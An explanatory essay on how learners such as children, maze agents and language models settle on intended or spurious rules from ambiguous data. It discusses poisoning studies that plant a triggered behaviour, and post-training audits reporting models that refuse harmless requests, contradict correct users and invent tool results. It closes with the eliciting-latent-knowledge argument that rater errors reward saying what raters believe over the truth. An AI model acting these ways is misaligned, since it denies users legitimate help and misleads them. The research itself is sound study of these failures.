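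Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the result as applying to simple behaviours with low stakes. Planting a behaviour also differs from correcting a spurious rule. The planted behaviour appeared only in response to a particular phrase, so ordinary text gave the model almost no practice in responding to that phrase in any other way. In a maze task, by contrast, every ambiguous maze rewards the mouse for going to the corner. More ambiguous data may therefore strengthen a spurious rule even though it is not evidence against the intended one.

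The share mattered far more in an experiment that Gu, Lyu and colleagues reported in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25 per cent of the training text or less. Above 30 per cent, it began to learn them steadily. At 20 per cent, its accuracy was still near zero even after it had processed each biography about 3,000 times.

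Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. In simplified form, let *r* be the share of biographies, *b* the improvement in predicting biographies from devoting one more unit of capacity to them, and *w* the improvement in predicting web text from devoting that unit to web text instead. Using it for biographies reduces the model's average error more only if

*r* × *b* > (1 − *r*) × *w*.

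A model trained for long enough tends towards the better use of its capacity, so below a critical share it learns almost no biographies, however often they recur. A larger model has already captured the most useful patterns in web text, so *w* is smaller and the critical share is lower. The argument also predicts that a model can learn more facts from fewer biographies. Gu and colleagues found this when they kept only some of the biographies but left *r* the same, which made each one recur more often and so raised *b*.

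These two results are compatible because a single planted behaviour takes up little of a large model's capacity, while hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts can exceed a small model's. The question rule seems closer to the planted behaviour, since one rule covers every sentence. But Gu and colleagues also found a critical share when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, a general skill rather than a list of facts. So a small network may also learn a rule only if it applies often enough.

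The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of a language model's pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage depended on the share and was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* are constants for a given model at a given point in training. They prove that if the training objective changed smoothly with the share of corrupted text, *a* would normally be 2, so doubling the share would quadruple the damage. In their experiments, *a* was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

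Halder and colleagues measured overall quality, while Souly and colleagues looked for one behaviour in one situation. A few hundred documents can determine how a model behaves in a rare situation without visibly affecting its average performance. Theorem 1 relies on the same difference between average and rare-case behaviour, since a mouse with the wrong goal can score nearly perfectly on average when the mazes that distinguish that goal from the intended one are rare.

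### Same data, different rules

Networks trained on the same mixture of data can learn different rules if they start with different random weights. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* by training each of their networks from 50 random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They used the artificial English questions from McCoy and colleagues' experiments. Every training question was ambiguous, so the share of disambiguating examples was always zero. The researchers instead varied the set of statements that the networks learned to repeat alongside the questions.

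Some of these statements had a relative clause inside the subject, like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and others had the clause at the end. Networks trained mostly on the first kind usually learned the main-clause rule, and those trained mostly on the second kind usually learned the first-auxiliary rule. With a mixture, the outcome depended on the random seed. When a tenth of the statements had the clause at the end, some networks settled on one rule and some on the other. Every stable network got either all or none of the disambiguating test questions right. The other networks' scores swung up and down throughout training.

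None of this was visible in the ordinary test scores, which were perfect for every seed. An average could also hide it. If half the networks follow the main-clause rule and half follow the first-auxiliary rule, the average on disambiguating questions is 50 per cent, although no network scores 50 per cent. A threshold taken from such an average is the point where the intended rule becomes the more likely outcome, so a designer who trains a single network could still get the spurious rule.

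The variety of the data also affected stability. Qin and colleagues used 50,000 statements with the clause inside the subject each time but varied the number of grammatical structures among them. With fewer than five structures, the networks learned to handle those structures but could not extend the rule to new ones. With between 5 and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the main-clause rule. A count of examples can therefore be misleading if most of them share a few patterns. These were small networks with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for larger models or for training on many tasks at once.

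Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied the maximum distance between the cheese and the corner in their rare mazes. Ordinary training gave poor results at every setting, even when the cheese could be anywhere, so the experiment does not show whether more variety would have helped. Agents trained with some of the regret-based methods did learn the right goal from a restricted range.

### Why the thresholds don't transfer

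The table brings together the thresholds for disambiguating examples. The counts for mazes are estimates from the length of training.

| Experiment | Learner | Share needed | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sentences (Warstadt and colleagues) | RoBERTa, 1 million words | More than 1% | More than 100 |
| Sorting sentences | RoBERTa, 10 million or 100 million words | 0.3–1% | 30–100 |
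| Sorting sentences | RoBERTa, 1 billion words | 0.1–0.3% | 10–30 |
| Sorting sentences | RoBERTa, about 30 billion words | 0–0.1% on some tasks | 0–10 |
| Cheese in the corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Mouse, ordinary training | About 10% | About 160,000 |
| Cheese in the corner | Mouse, regret-based selection | 1% or less | Varies, because the program reuses rare mazes |
| Cheese on a dish | Mouse, ordinary training | About 1% | About 16,000 |
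| Keys and chests | Mouse, ordinary training | About 10% | About 310,000 |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Game-playing agent, ordinary training | 2% or less | Not known |

With ordinary training, the mice needed more than a hundred times, and often thousands of times, as many examples as the language models that switched. One likely reason is that RoBERTa already represented the grammatical features when the sorting tasks began, while the mice had to learn everything from the mazes, including how to navigate. The threshold for fine-tuning a pretrained model is probably closer to RoBERTa's than to the mice's, but only if the model already represents the feature that the intended rule depends on.

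Thresholds also depend on how easy the spurious alternative is to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a 2021 finding by Charles Lovering and colleagues that two things predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model: how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. A feature that is hard to extract therefore needs more evidence. This fits the results for title-style capitals and for the dish that appeared on six grids.

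*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments in which image models relied on a feature with a simple relationship to the label, although another feature predicted the label better. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a small network. The intended rule, that exactly one of two things is true, requires the network to combine two inputs, whereas it can use the spurious feature directly. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature always comes to dominate.

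The researchers also used different thresholds. For the sorting tasks, the threshold is the point at which the grammatical feature begins to predominate overall, though many individual cases may still fail. For the mice, it is the point below which the reward in distinguishing mazes drops. A designer who needs the intended rule to hold almost every time would need a stricter standard than either, and probably more examples.

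The safest way to find the threshold for a new task is to repeat the experiment with the learner in question, adding disambiguating examples in steps and training from several seeds at each step. Doing this with two sizes of training set would show whether the number or the share of disambiguating examples matters more. If 100 are enough among 10,000 examples but not among 100,000, the threshold depends at least partly on the share.

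## Learning the intended rule from indirect evidence

The number of disambiguating examples matters less if a learner can work out the intended rule without them. A child hears thousands of simple questions, and many relative clauses in sentences that aren't questions. Together, these may make the main-clause rule much more probable. If so, counting only the disambiguating questions would leave out most of the evidence.

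### How ordinary sentences can favour the right question

Suppose a learner has heard four sentences: "The dog is hungry", "Is the dog hungry?", "I saw the dog that is in the corner" and "The dog that is in the corner is hungry". It could store each one as a separate pattern. Or it could notice that "the dog" and "the dog that is in the corner" appear in the same places, treat both as noun phrases, and write rules for building sentences (the arrow means "can consist of"):

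- noun phrase → "the dog"
- noun phrase → noun phrase + "that is in the corner"
- statement → noun phrase + "is hungry"
- question → "is" + noun phrase + "hungry"

Putting the longer noun phrase into the last rule gives "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", a question the learner has never heard. The rules cannot produce "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", because no rule builds the phrase "the dog that in the corner".

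Even a learner that never hears a disambiguating question has a reason to prefer these rules, because they are shorter. If 10 kinds of noun phrase can each appear in 20 kinds of sentence, a learner that stores patterns needs 200 of them, while one that uses noun phrases needs about 30 rules. Every kind of sentence adds to the saving, whether or not it is a question. But the shorter grammar also allows combinations that nobody says, which makes it worse at predicting the sentences the learner hears. Whether speech to children favours the shorter grammar therefore depends on which sentences that speech contains.

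### What word pairs can do

In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen reported that a much simpler learner, without any grammar, could tell correct questions from incorrect ones. Their program only counted how often one word followed another. They trained it on 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children between 13 and 21 months old. None of these utterances was a yes-or-no question with a relative clause on its subject. They tested it on 100 pairs of such questions, each with one correct and one incorrect question. It assigned the higher probability to the correct question in 96 pairs.

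Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment, got 87 pairs right, and worked out why. The program estimates the probability that one word follows another as

½ × (count of the pair ÷ count of the first word) + ½ × (count of the second word ÷ count of all words).

If the pair never occurs in the training text, the first half is zero and the estimate depends only on the second word. For example, "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" differ in three word pairs. The first has "who is", "is crying" and "crying hurt", and the second has "who crying", "crying is" and "is hurt". Neither "is crying" nor "who crying" occurred in the training text, so they get the same probability and cancel out. "Crying hurt" and "is hurt" cancel in the same way. The remaining pairs are "who is", which occurred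 12 times, and "crying is", which never occurred. The program therefore rates the correct question as about 19 times more probable than the incorrect one.

Every correct question in the test contained "who is" or "that is", and these word pairs accounted for 80 of the program's 87 successes. All 35 occurrences of the pairs in the training text came from sentences like "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose", not from relative clauses. The program succeeded because English happens to use the same words in both kinds of sentence.

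The next table shows the results when Kam and colleagues removed this coincidence or changed the type of question. A tie means the program gave both sentences the same probability.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with "who is" or "that is" | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| The same, with relative pronouns marked as separate words | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
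| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions that front the main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

The result in the third row is better than guessing, since the program was right on 35 of the 50 test pairs for which it had a preference. Word pairs may therefore hold some useful information, but far less than the original result suggested. Kam and colleagues point out that a more powerful statistical learner might still do well on all these questions. But their results show that one type of test question cannot distinguish a learner that has learned how to form questions from one that has only learned that "who is" is a common phrase.

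### Comparing whole grammars

In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010) tested the argument about short grammars directly. They took what adults said to Adam, one of the two children whose transcripts Legate and Yang had searched, and replaced each word with its class, so that "Eagles can fly" became "noun, auxiliary, verb". After they removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complicated types, 21,671 sentences remained. These had 2,336 different patterns and included no disambiguating yes-or-no questions.

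They then asked which grammar was most probable given these patterns. For a grammar *G* of type *T*, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*G*, *T* | data) ∝ P(data | *G*) × P(*G* | *T*) × P(*T*).

P(*T*) is the same for every type, so it does not favour nested grammars. P(*G* | *T*) is larger for simpler grammars, and P(data | *G*) is larger for grammars that predict the data more accurately.

The table shows some of their results converted into bits, as in Hsu and Chater's calculations, so the grammar with the lowest total is the most probable. A word-by-word grammar builds each sentence in one direction and has no phrases it can reuse in the middle of different sentences.

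| Grammar | Rules | Bits for the grammar | Bits for the sentences | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every pattern | 2,336 | 97,540 | 26,140 | 123,680 |
| Any word class can follow any other | 25 | 370 | 57,860 | 58,230 |
| Best handwritten word-by-word grammar | 169 | 3,010 | 37,070 | 40,080 |
| Best handwritten nested grammar | 120 | 2,260 | 37,670 | 39,930 |

The nested grammar predicts the sentences slightly less well than the word-by-word grammar, but its rules are so much shorter that it scores better overall. The difference of about 150 bits corresponds to odds of more than 10^43 to 1 in its favour. When the researchers had a computer search for improvements to the handwritten grammars, the gap grew to about 450 bits. That is still only about 1 per cent of the total, and nobody can search all possible grammars, so a better word-by-word grammar might exist.

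Adam's transcripts contain the statement "Eagles that are alive can fly" but not the matching question. Both nested grammars still accept the correct question, "Can eagles that are alive fly?", and reject the incorrect one, "Are eagles that alive can fly?", while the word-by-word grammars reject both. A nested grammar was already the most probable after the first transcript, an hour of conversation recorded when Adam was two years and three months old. Perfors and colleagues conclude that a learner may need less data to discover that a language has nested phrases than to learn all its specific rules.

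This doesn't mean that a two-year-old could do it in an hour. The learner began with several advantages:

- It knew the class of every word.
- It could represent both nested and word-by-word grammars.
- It preferred simple grammars.
- It did not have to find good grammars by itself, since the researchers wrote most of the candidates.

Perfors and colleagues argue that the ability to represent nested structures and the preference for simplicity are not specific to language, since people also use nested structures to represent, for example, family trees and plans. The assumption that the learner already knows the word classes is harder to justify, because a child has to learn them.

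The result also depends on how the learner treats repeated sentences. Perfors and colleagues first counted each pattern once, however often Adam heard it. When they counted every sentence, the word-by-word grammars scored better by about 14,500 bits, because repetition makes accurate prediction matter more but does not lengthen the grammar. They then tried a model in which speakers sometimes reuse a whole stored sentence, such as "How's it going?", instead of building a new one. The nested grammar came out ahead again, by about 430 bits. The model is reasonable, but the same transcripts can favour either kind of grammar depending on an assumption about memory.

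A learner like this also acquires less than an English speaker does. Its grammar does not connect questions to statements, so it cannot identify which verb "can" belongs with in "Can eagles that fly eat?" Berwick and colleagues wanted that ability explained. Perfors and colleagues reply that they are addressing the more basic problem of how a learner discovers phrases, which any rule about questions would have to use.

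### Neural networks on the same kind of speech

*How poor is the stimulus?* reported in 2023 that neural networks did not learn the same thing. The study trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers to predict the next word in 9.6 million words of speech to children. The networks worked with actual words instead of word classes, and their design did not favour nested phrases.

In one test, each network assigned probabilities to six questions based on a statement such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try". Only one question was ranked first less often than the correct one, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The question ranked first most often was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" It differs from the correct question only in its first word, so the networks apparently failed to connect that word with "try" at the end. Two of the six questions put the main-clause auxiliary first and left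 the relative clause intact. The networks ranked one of these two first about a quarter of the time, less than the third expected from random choice.

The same networks did well on many other tests of grammar, so they had not simply failed to learn English. Networks trained to turn statements into questions also generalised in ways that depended on word order and particular words.

These were small networks, and later researchers have had more success. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which longer training, more varied sentences or information about meaning helped, although most used artificial sentences. The comparison with Perfors and colleagues is still useful because both studies used transcribed speech to children. The learner that favoured short grammars learned more from less text.

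### Deleting the direct evidence

If a network trained on ordinary text knows a rule, it may have learned it from direct evidence, indirect evidence or both. Researchers can find out by deleting the direct evidence from the text, training a new network on the rest, and testing whether it knows the rule. In 2024, Abhinav Patil and colleagues did this with text written for adults, and Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald did it for a rare construction. Yang and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that language models can learn from related sentences.

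Yang and colleagues then applied the method to amounts of text that a child might hear. They made two versions of their child-style corpus at 10, 30 and 50 million words, with the same number of sentences in both versions at each size. One version excluded every sentence that their filters had flagged as possible direct evidence about questions or reflexives, while the other included flagged sentences at their natural rates. They trained three networks of each type on every version and tested them on the same sentence pairs as the Wikipedia networks.

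The tests covered four parts of grammar: questions, reflexives such as "herself", the limits on "wanna", and islands. Islands are phrases that a question word cannot come from. English speakers can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?", but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", because "after seeing" is an island.

The table shows the average scores of the transformers. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

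| Words of training text | Flagged sentences | Questions | Reflexives | Islands | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Removed | 55.7% | 52.8% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| 10 million | Included | 55.0% | 53.4% | 67.9% | 64.9% |
| 30 million | Removed | 54.7% | 57.6% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| 30 million | Included | 53.3% | 57.3% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| 50 million | Removed | 53.8% | 65.1% | 72.2% | 84.9% |
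| 50 million | Included | 54.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn about nested structure from indirect evidence alone, because the transformers scored above 50 per cent in all four areas without the flagged sentences. For questions, their score of 55.7 per cent is too low to support that conclusion. The program that counts sequences of up to five words scored 60.7 per cent on the same 10 million words, also without the flagged sentences. That program cannot represent nested phrases, so a transformer could have got its score from similar information.

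The transformers' success was also narrow. Without the flagged sentences, those trained on 10 million words scored 61.5 per cent on questions like "Will the man who did read the book leave?", where the man does the reading. They scored 54.0 per cent when someone else was the subject of the relative clause, as in "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", and 51.5 per cent when the question also left out "who". The word-pair program had also done best on the first kind of relative clause, though for a reason that may not apply to transformers.

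The improvement on reflexives is hard to interpret for another reason. In one of the example pairs, "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct and "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not. In another, the correct sentence is "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". A network that always matched the reflexive to the nearest noun would get both pairs right. If the other pairs are similar, a high score does not show that a network has learned the intended rule instead of this spurious one.

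### Why including direct evidence made so little difference

Including the flagged sentences changed the scores on questions by less than 1.5 percentage points at every size. The question filter flagged about 3,000 of the 1.4 million sentences in the 10-million-word corpus, or about 0.2 per cent. If one in seven was a real disambiguating question, as in Nina's transcripts, the networks had about 440 examples. That is more than half the number a child might hear by the age of three, but including them had no clear effect.

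The experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points on questions, however, because chance alone may move the average scores by more than that. The filters had no direct evidence about "wanna" or islands to remove, yet some of those scores differed by much more between the two versions of the corpus, including by almost 13 points for "wanna" at 10 million words. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting other questions made the ones with "wanna" more prominent, but the filters removed only about 0.3 per cent of all sentences, which would hardly change the share of any other kind. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation, since there were only three runs for each version.

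The filtered text may still have contained direct evidence. The question filter detected relative clauses, so it would have left in questions like "If you don't need this, can I have it?", which Pullum and Scholz count as disambiguating. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sentences they treated as indirect evidence may have been important for learning the rule.

By contrast, 100 disambiguating sentences were enough for most models in Warstadt and colleagues' sorting tasks, where models had to sort those sentences correctly to do well. A network that predicts every word in a 10-million-word text gains very little from getting a few hundred unusual questions right.

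### Networks and children

Yang and colleagues chose 50 million words as an upper estimate of what a child hears by the age of five. After that much text, the transformers still scored about 54 per cent on questions. In experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, children aged between three years two months and four years seven months produced correct questions 38 per cent of the time, and older children, up to almost six, did so 80 per cent of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable with the networks' scores, because the children had to form questions and the networks only had to choose between two. But the children improved a great deal with age, while the networks did not improve with more text.

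Children don't learn the rule perfectly either. Perfors and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which children aged six and seven occasionally produced questions like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?", where the first "can" comes from the relative clause.

Yang and colleagues report that children's accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5 per cent at about four to 89.4 per cent at about six. The transformers reached 73.1 per cent when trained on 100 million words, more than most estimates of what a child that age has heard.

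A learner that starts with more structure may learn more from the same text. Yang and colleagues also trained a transformer that used an automatic parser's analysis of each sentence to guide which words it connected. Trained on 10 million words, it did better than an ordinary transformer on questions and reflexives, but not on islands. This fits the idea that ordinary sentences contain evidence that standard networks don't use. The result doesn't show that a child could use that evidence without help, because the parser supplied structure that a child would have to discover.

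Training on much more text also helps. GPT-2 scored 78.7 per cent on questions after training on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, scored at least 96.8 per cent on each of the three types of question when Yang and colleagues asked it which of two sentences was grammatical. Neither result shows how much a model can learn from indirect evidence, because text on that scale contains many disambiguating questions and probably linguists' explanations of them.

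### A reply from the defenders of innate knowledge

Even if networks could learn to form questions from indirect evidence, other parts of grammar might be harder. *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) tested two exceptions to the rule about islands. The first is "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", which means that I know who will soon be annoyed by John talking to them. The sentence has two gaps where a name could go, one after "talking to" and one after "annoy". Filling only the second gives "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon", which is ungrammatical. Linguists call the first gap parasitic because it is acceptable only if the second is there too.

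The other exception involves "and". "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is not. The question word has to leave a gap in both halves.

Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of sentences like these. The smallest was trained on 8.6 million tokens of speech to children, and the most capable was GPT-3. To pass, a model only had to assign a higher probability to the grammatical continuation ("soon") than to the ungrammatical one ("you"). GPT-3 passed on 40.9 per cent of the parasitic gaps and 71.6 per cent of the sentences with "and". No other model passed on more than 18.1 per cent of the parasitic gaps or 30.1 per cent of the sentences with "and".

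A model might fail this test just because "you" is a very common word, so Lan and colleagues also checked whether a model's preference for "soon" was stronger when the sentence began "I know who", which calls for a gap, than when it began "I know that", which doesn't. Most models did better on this second test, but only GPT-3 and another large model, GPT-J, did convincingly well. The researchers estimate that a person would need more than 10,000 years to hear as much language as either model had processed.

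Lan and colleagues tested whether the smaller models failed because their text contained too little evidence or because they were poor learners. They retrained a transformer on Wikipedia with 200 extra sentences they had generated from templates. The next table shows the transformer's scores before and after retraining.

| Construction | "Soon" more probable than "you" | Stronger preference for "soon" after "who" |
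|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | 1.3% → 5.3% | 14.4% → 65.5% |
| Gaps on both sides of "and" | 13.7% → 35.8% | 56.7% → 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues take the improvement as tentative evidence that the original text contained too little evidence. This is a reasonable reading of the second test for the sentences with "and". But even after seeing examples of parasitic gaps, the network preferred the ungrammatical sentence about 95 per cent of the time, so its limitations must explain part of the failure. The experiment also had only one training run. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the original text may contain other evidence that a better learner could use, and Perfors and colleagues' work on question formation gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

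The extra sentences made up only about 0.006 per cent of the training text, yet they had a large effect, whereas the researchers could detect no effect from the disambiguating questions in Yang and colleagues' corpus. One likely reason is that the extra sentences closely resembled the test sentences, and many of both began with "I know who John". The questions in ordinary text were much more varied and often differed from the test questions in wording and structure.

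The newest model that Lan and colleagues tested was GPT-3, so their results provide little evidence about current models. GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent on all three types of island in Yang and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not include either exception. Even a perfect score from a current model would not settle the argument about children, because such models train on far more words than a child could hear. Success by a model trained on only a few years' worth of speech would be much stronger evidence.

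### What a count can miss

Lan and colleagues, drawing on Perfors and colleagues, point out that counting examples can underestimate or overestimate the evidence available to a learner. A learner may be able to use sentences that the researcher did not count. Adam's transcripts contain no disambiguating yes-or-no questions, but they still favour a grammar that forms such questions correctly. A learner may also treat counted examples as noise. The networks trained on 10 million words were probably trained on hundreds of disambiguating questions, but they did no better than networks trained on none.

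The number of examples therefore does not show whether the evidence is adequate or whether a learner will use it. To find out which rule a model has learned, researchers still have to test it on cases where the rules disagree. They can then compare models trained with and without the examples to see whether the examples made the difference.

That comparison requires training the model several times, which is affordable for models trained on 50 million words but extremely expensive for the largest language models. Researchers can use smaller models instead, but if a small model fails to learn from indirect evidence, that is weak evidence that a larger one would fail too.

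## Intended and spurious rules in the post-training of language models

Developers assemble post-training data in batches, such as requests for code to teach an assistant to write code, or dangerous requests to teach it to refuse them. Since few batches show when the model should not use a behaviour, it also learns to connect the behaviour with anything else the examples have in common. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training.

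When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in late 2025, replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The model got the sum right, so ignorance of arithmetic can't explain the answer. Something in the question apparently prompted it to contradict the user.

Haiku's answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 20 attempts at each question, it always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never answered no to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues could see no clear pattern in which wordings led to a no.

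### Rejecting real inventions

The researchers learned more from Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) post-trained on about 940,000 public examples. One of its data sets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these are questions about inventions that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with answers that correct the mistake.

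The intended generalisation is to reject false claims about inventions. A spurious alternative is to reject any claim about an invention in a question that begins "When did". The 250 examples fit both rules, and Tülu 3 learned something close to the spurious one. It gave users the false answer that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. A "When did" question about a real invention, paired with a correct answer, would distinguish the two rules.

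Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of false and true invention questions. Adding true ones or removing false ones made the models less likely to reject real inventions. Every model still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims, so the improvement did not require giving up the intended behaviour. Leaving out the whole data set of 11,000 prompts also reduced the rejection of real inventions. Examples unrelated to inventors can therefore make the spurious rule more likely by making the model quicker to contradict people in general.

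### Searching for misplaced behaviour

A developer can test for a spurious rule only after thinking of it. Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF to find unexpected ones. It starts from a long list of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that each combine up to five attributes. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks a written standard, such as a rule against contradicting users who are right.

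SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and uses them to choose attributes for the next round. An attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it. An attribute found in two kept prompts, with scores of 90 and 70, has a weight of 160, so SURF is twice as likely to choose it as one found in a single kept prompt with a score of 80. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel for up to 20 rounds.

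The table shows the percentage of 75 final results that the judge counted as failures in each search.

| Model | Refusing harmless requests | Wrongly contradicting the user | Focusing on the task and ignoring the user's other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
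| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

A score of 100 means that SURF found 75 harmless requests that the model refused, not that the model refuses all harmless requests. The scores don't measure how often the model fails on ordinary prompts. A low score may mean that the model rarely fails or that the search worked badly. Murray and colleagues mention both explanations for the low scores in mathematics.

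However, the failures recurred when the researchers rewrote the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. Except in mathematics, the models generally failed tens of per cent of the time. Adding the long instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. All these models have since had successors, which may behave differently.

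### Tracing a failure to its data

A second tool, TURF, looks for the training examples behind a failure. It identifies the feature that made the answer a failure, such as "provides extensive code examples", and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of answers in the training data. It then counts how often each feature appears in the prompts for those answers. If one of the most common features also appears in the prompt that caused the failure, that feature is probably the cue.

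Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded requests unrelated to programming. TURF found formal and elaborate vocabulary in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses come from a single set of coding problems.

A model can learn an overly broad rule from very few examples. Only 220 prompts, or 0.023 per cent of the data, teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it. Disambiguating questions made up a larger share of the sentences Nina heard. Tülu 3 still learned who made it, but it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. A few questions about who made those models, with correct answers, might have prevented this mistake.

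TURF finds correlations, so its results need testing. In one mathematics data set, 23 per cent of the prompts contained LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics data. Many of the answers in that data set used a Python program for algebra, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the program 50 per cent more often. It made up the program's results, which were often wrong, and its accuracy fell.

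The habit persisted through a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems. Other accidental habits also grew stronger or weaker during the later stages but generally didn't disappear. The largest version of Tülu 3, with 405 billion parameters, also had these habits.

### "I hope it is correct"

Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues found the phrase in more than 100,000 training examples. When a problem had parts numbered 1 and 2, the answer contained the phrase 93 per cent of the time.

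They treated the phrase as a harmless test case and trained models on different numbers of two-part problems with and without it. Models that never saw the phrase in post-training never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. Models used the phrase more often when trained on more examples containing it, and less often when trained on more examples lacking it.

This experiment measures disambiguating evidence, but in an unusual mixture of examples. Suppose the intended rule is to solve the problem and stop, and the spurious rule is to solve it and add the phrase. The rules disagree on every two-part problem, so none of these examples is ambiguous. An answer supports the spurious rule if it includes the phrase and the intended rule otherwise.

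If 100,000 answers contain the phrase and make up 93 per cent of the total, about 7,500 do not contain it. In the sentence-sorting tasks, far fewer disambiguating examples, just 100, were enough for most models, but those models had no examples favouring the spurious rule. Counting only the evidence for the intended rule can therefore be misleading.

Murray and colleagues conclude that Tülu 3 learned a probability of using the phrase, instead of choosing one rule and applying it every time, so the result also differs from a threshold. This makes sense for a model that learns by predicting text, because when nothing else in the problem shows whether the phrase will follow, the best prediction is a probability equal to the phrase's frequency. This hardly matters for a stray phrase, but if a model learned honesty in the same way, it could be dishonest some of the time even if a large majority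 of its training examples were honest.

### When the labels favour the wrong rule

The extra phrase is easy to see and remove. The problem is harder when the people who label the data make mistakes in the cases that separate the rules. Suppose raters reward the better of two answers, and the intended rule is "say what is true". Where raters can recognise the truth, "say what raters believe" gives the same answers. The two rules give different answers only when raters believe a falsehood, and then they may reward it.

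*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this argument with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show, and its developers train another part of it, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People watch the video and supply the training answers. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the system's own information about the room into an answer. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers unless something has fooled the person, such as a thief tampering with the camera.

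If the people labelling the data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not. For example, suppose a data set has 100,000 labelled answers. In 99,950 cases, a typical rater would believe the truth, and the labels are right. In the other 50, a typical rater would find a falsehood more convincing. The actual raters reject the falsehood in 20 of these cases and reward it in 30. The table shows how many labels each rule matches.

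| Rule | Truth is convincing (99,950) | Label is right (20) | Label is wrong (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | 99,950 | 20 | 0 | 99,970 |
| Say what a typical rater would believe | 99,950 | 0 | 30 | 99,980 |
| Say what this particular rater will believe | 99,950 | 20 | 30 | 100,000 |

The honest rule fits the data slightly worse than the typical-rater rule. A test set labelled by the same raters would also make the honest rule look worse, though only by about one answer in 10,000.

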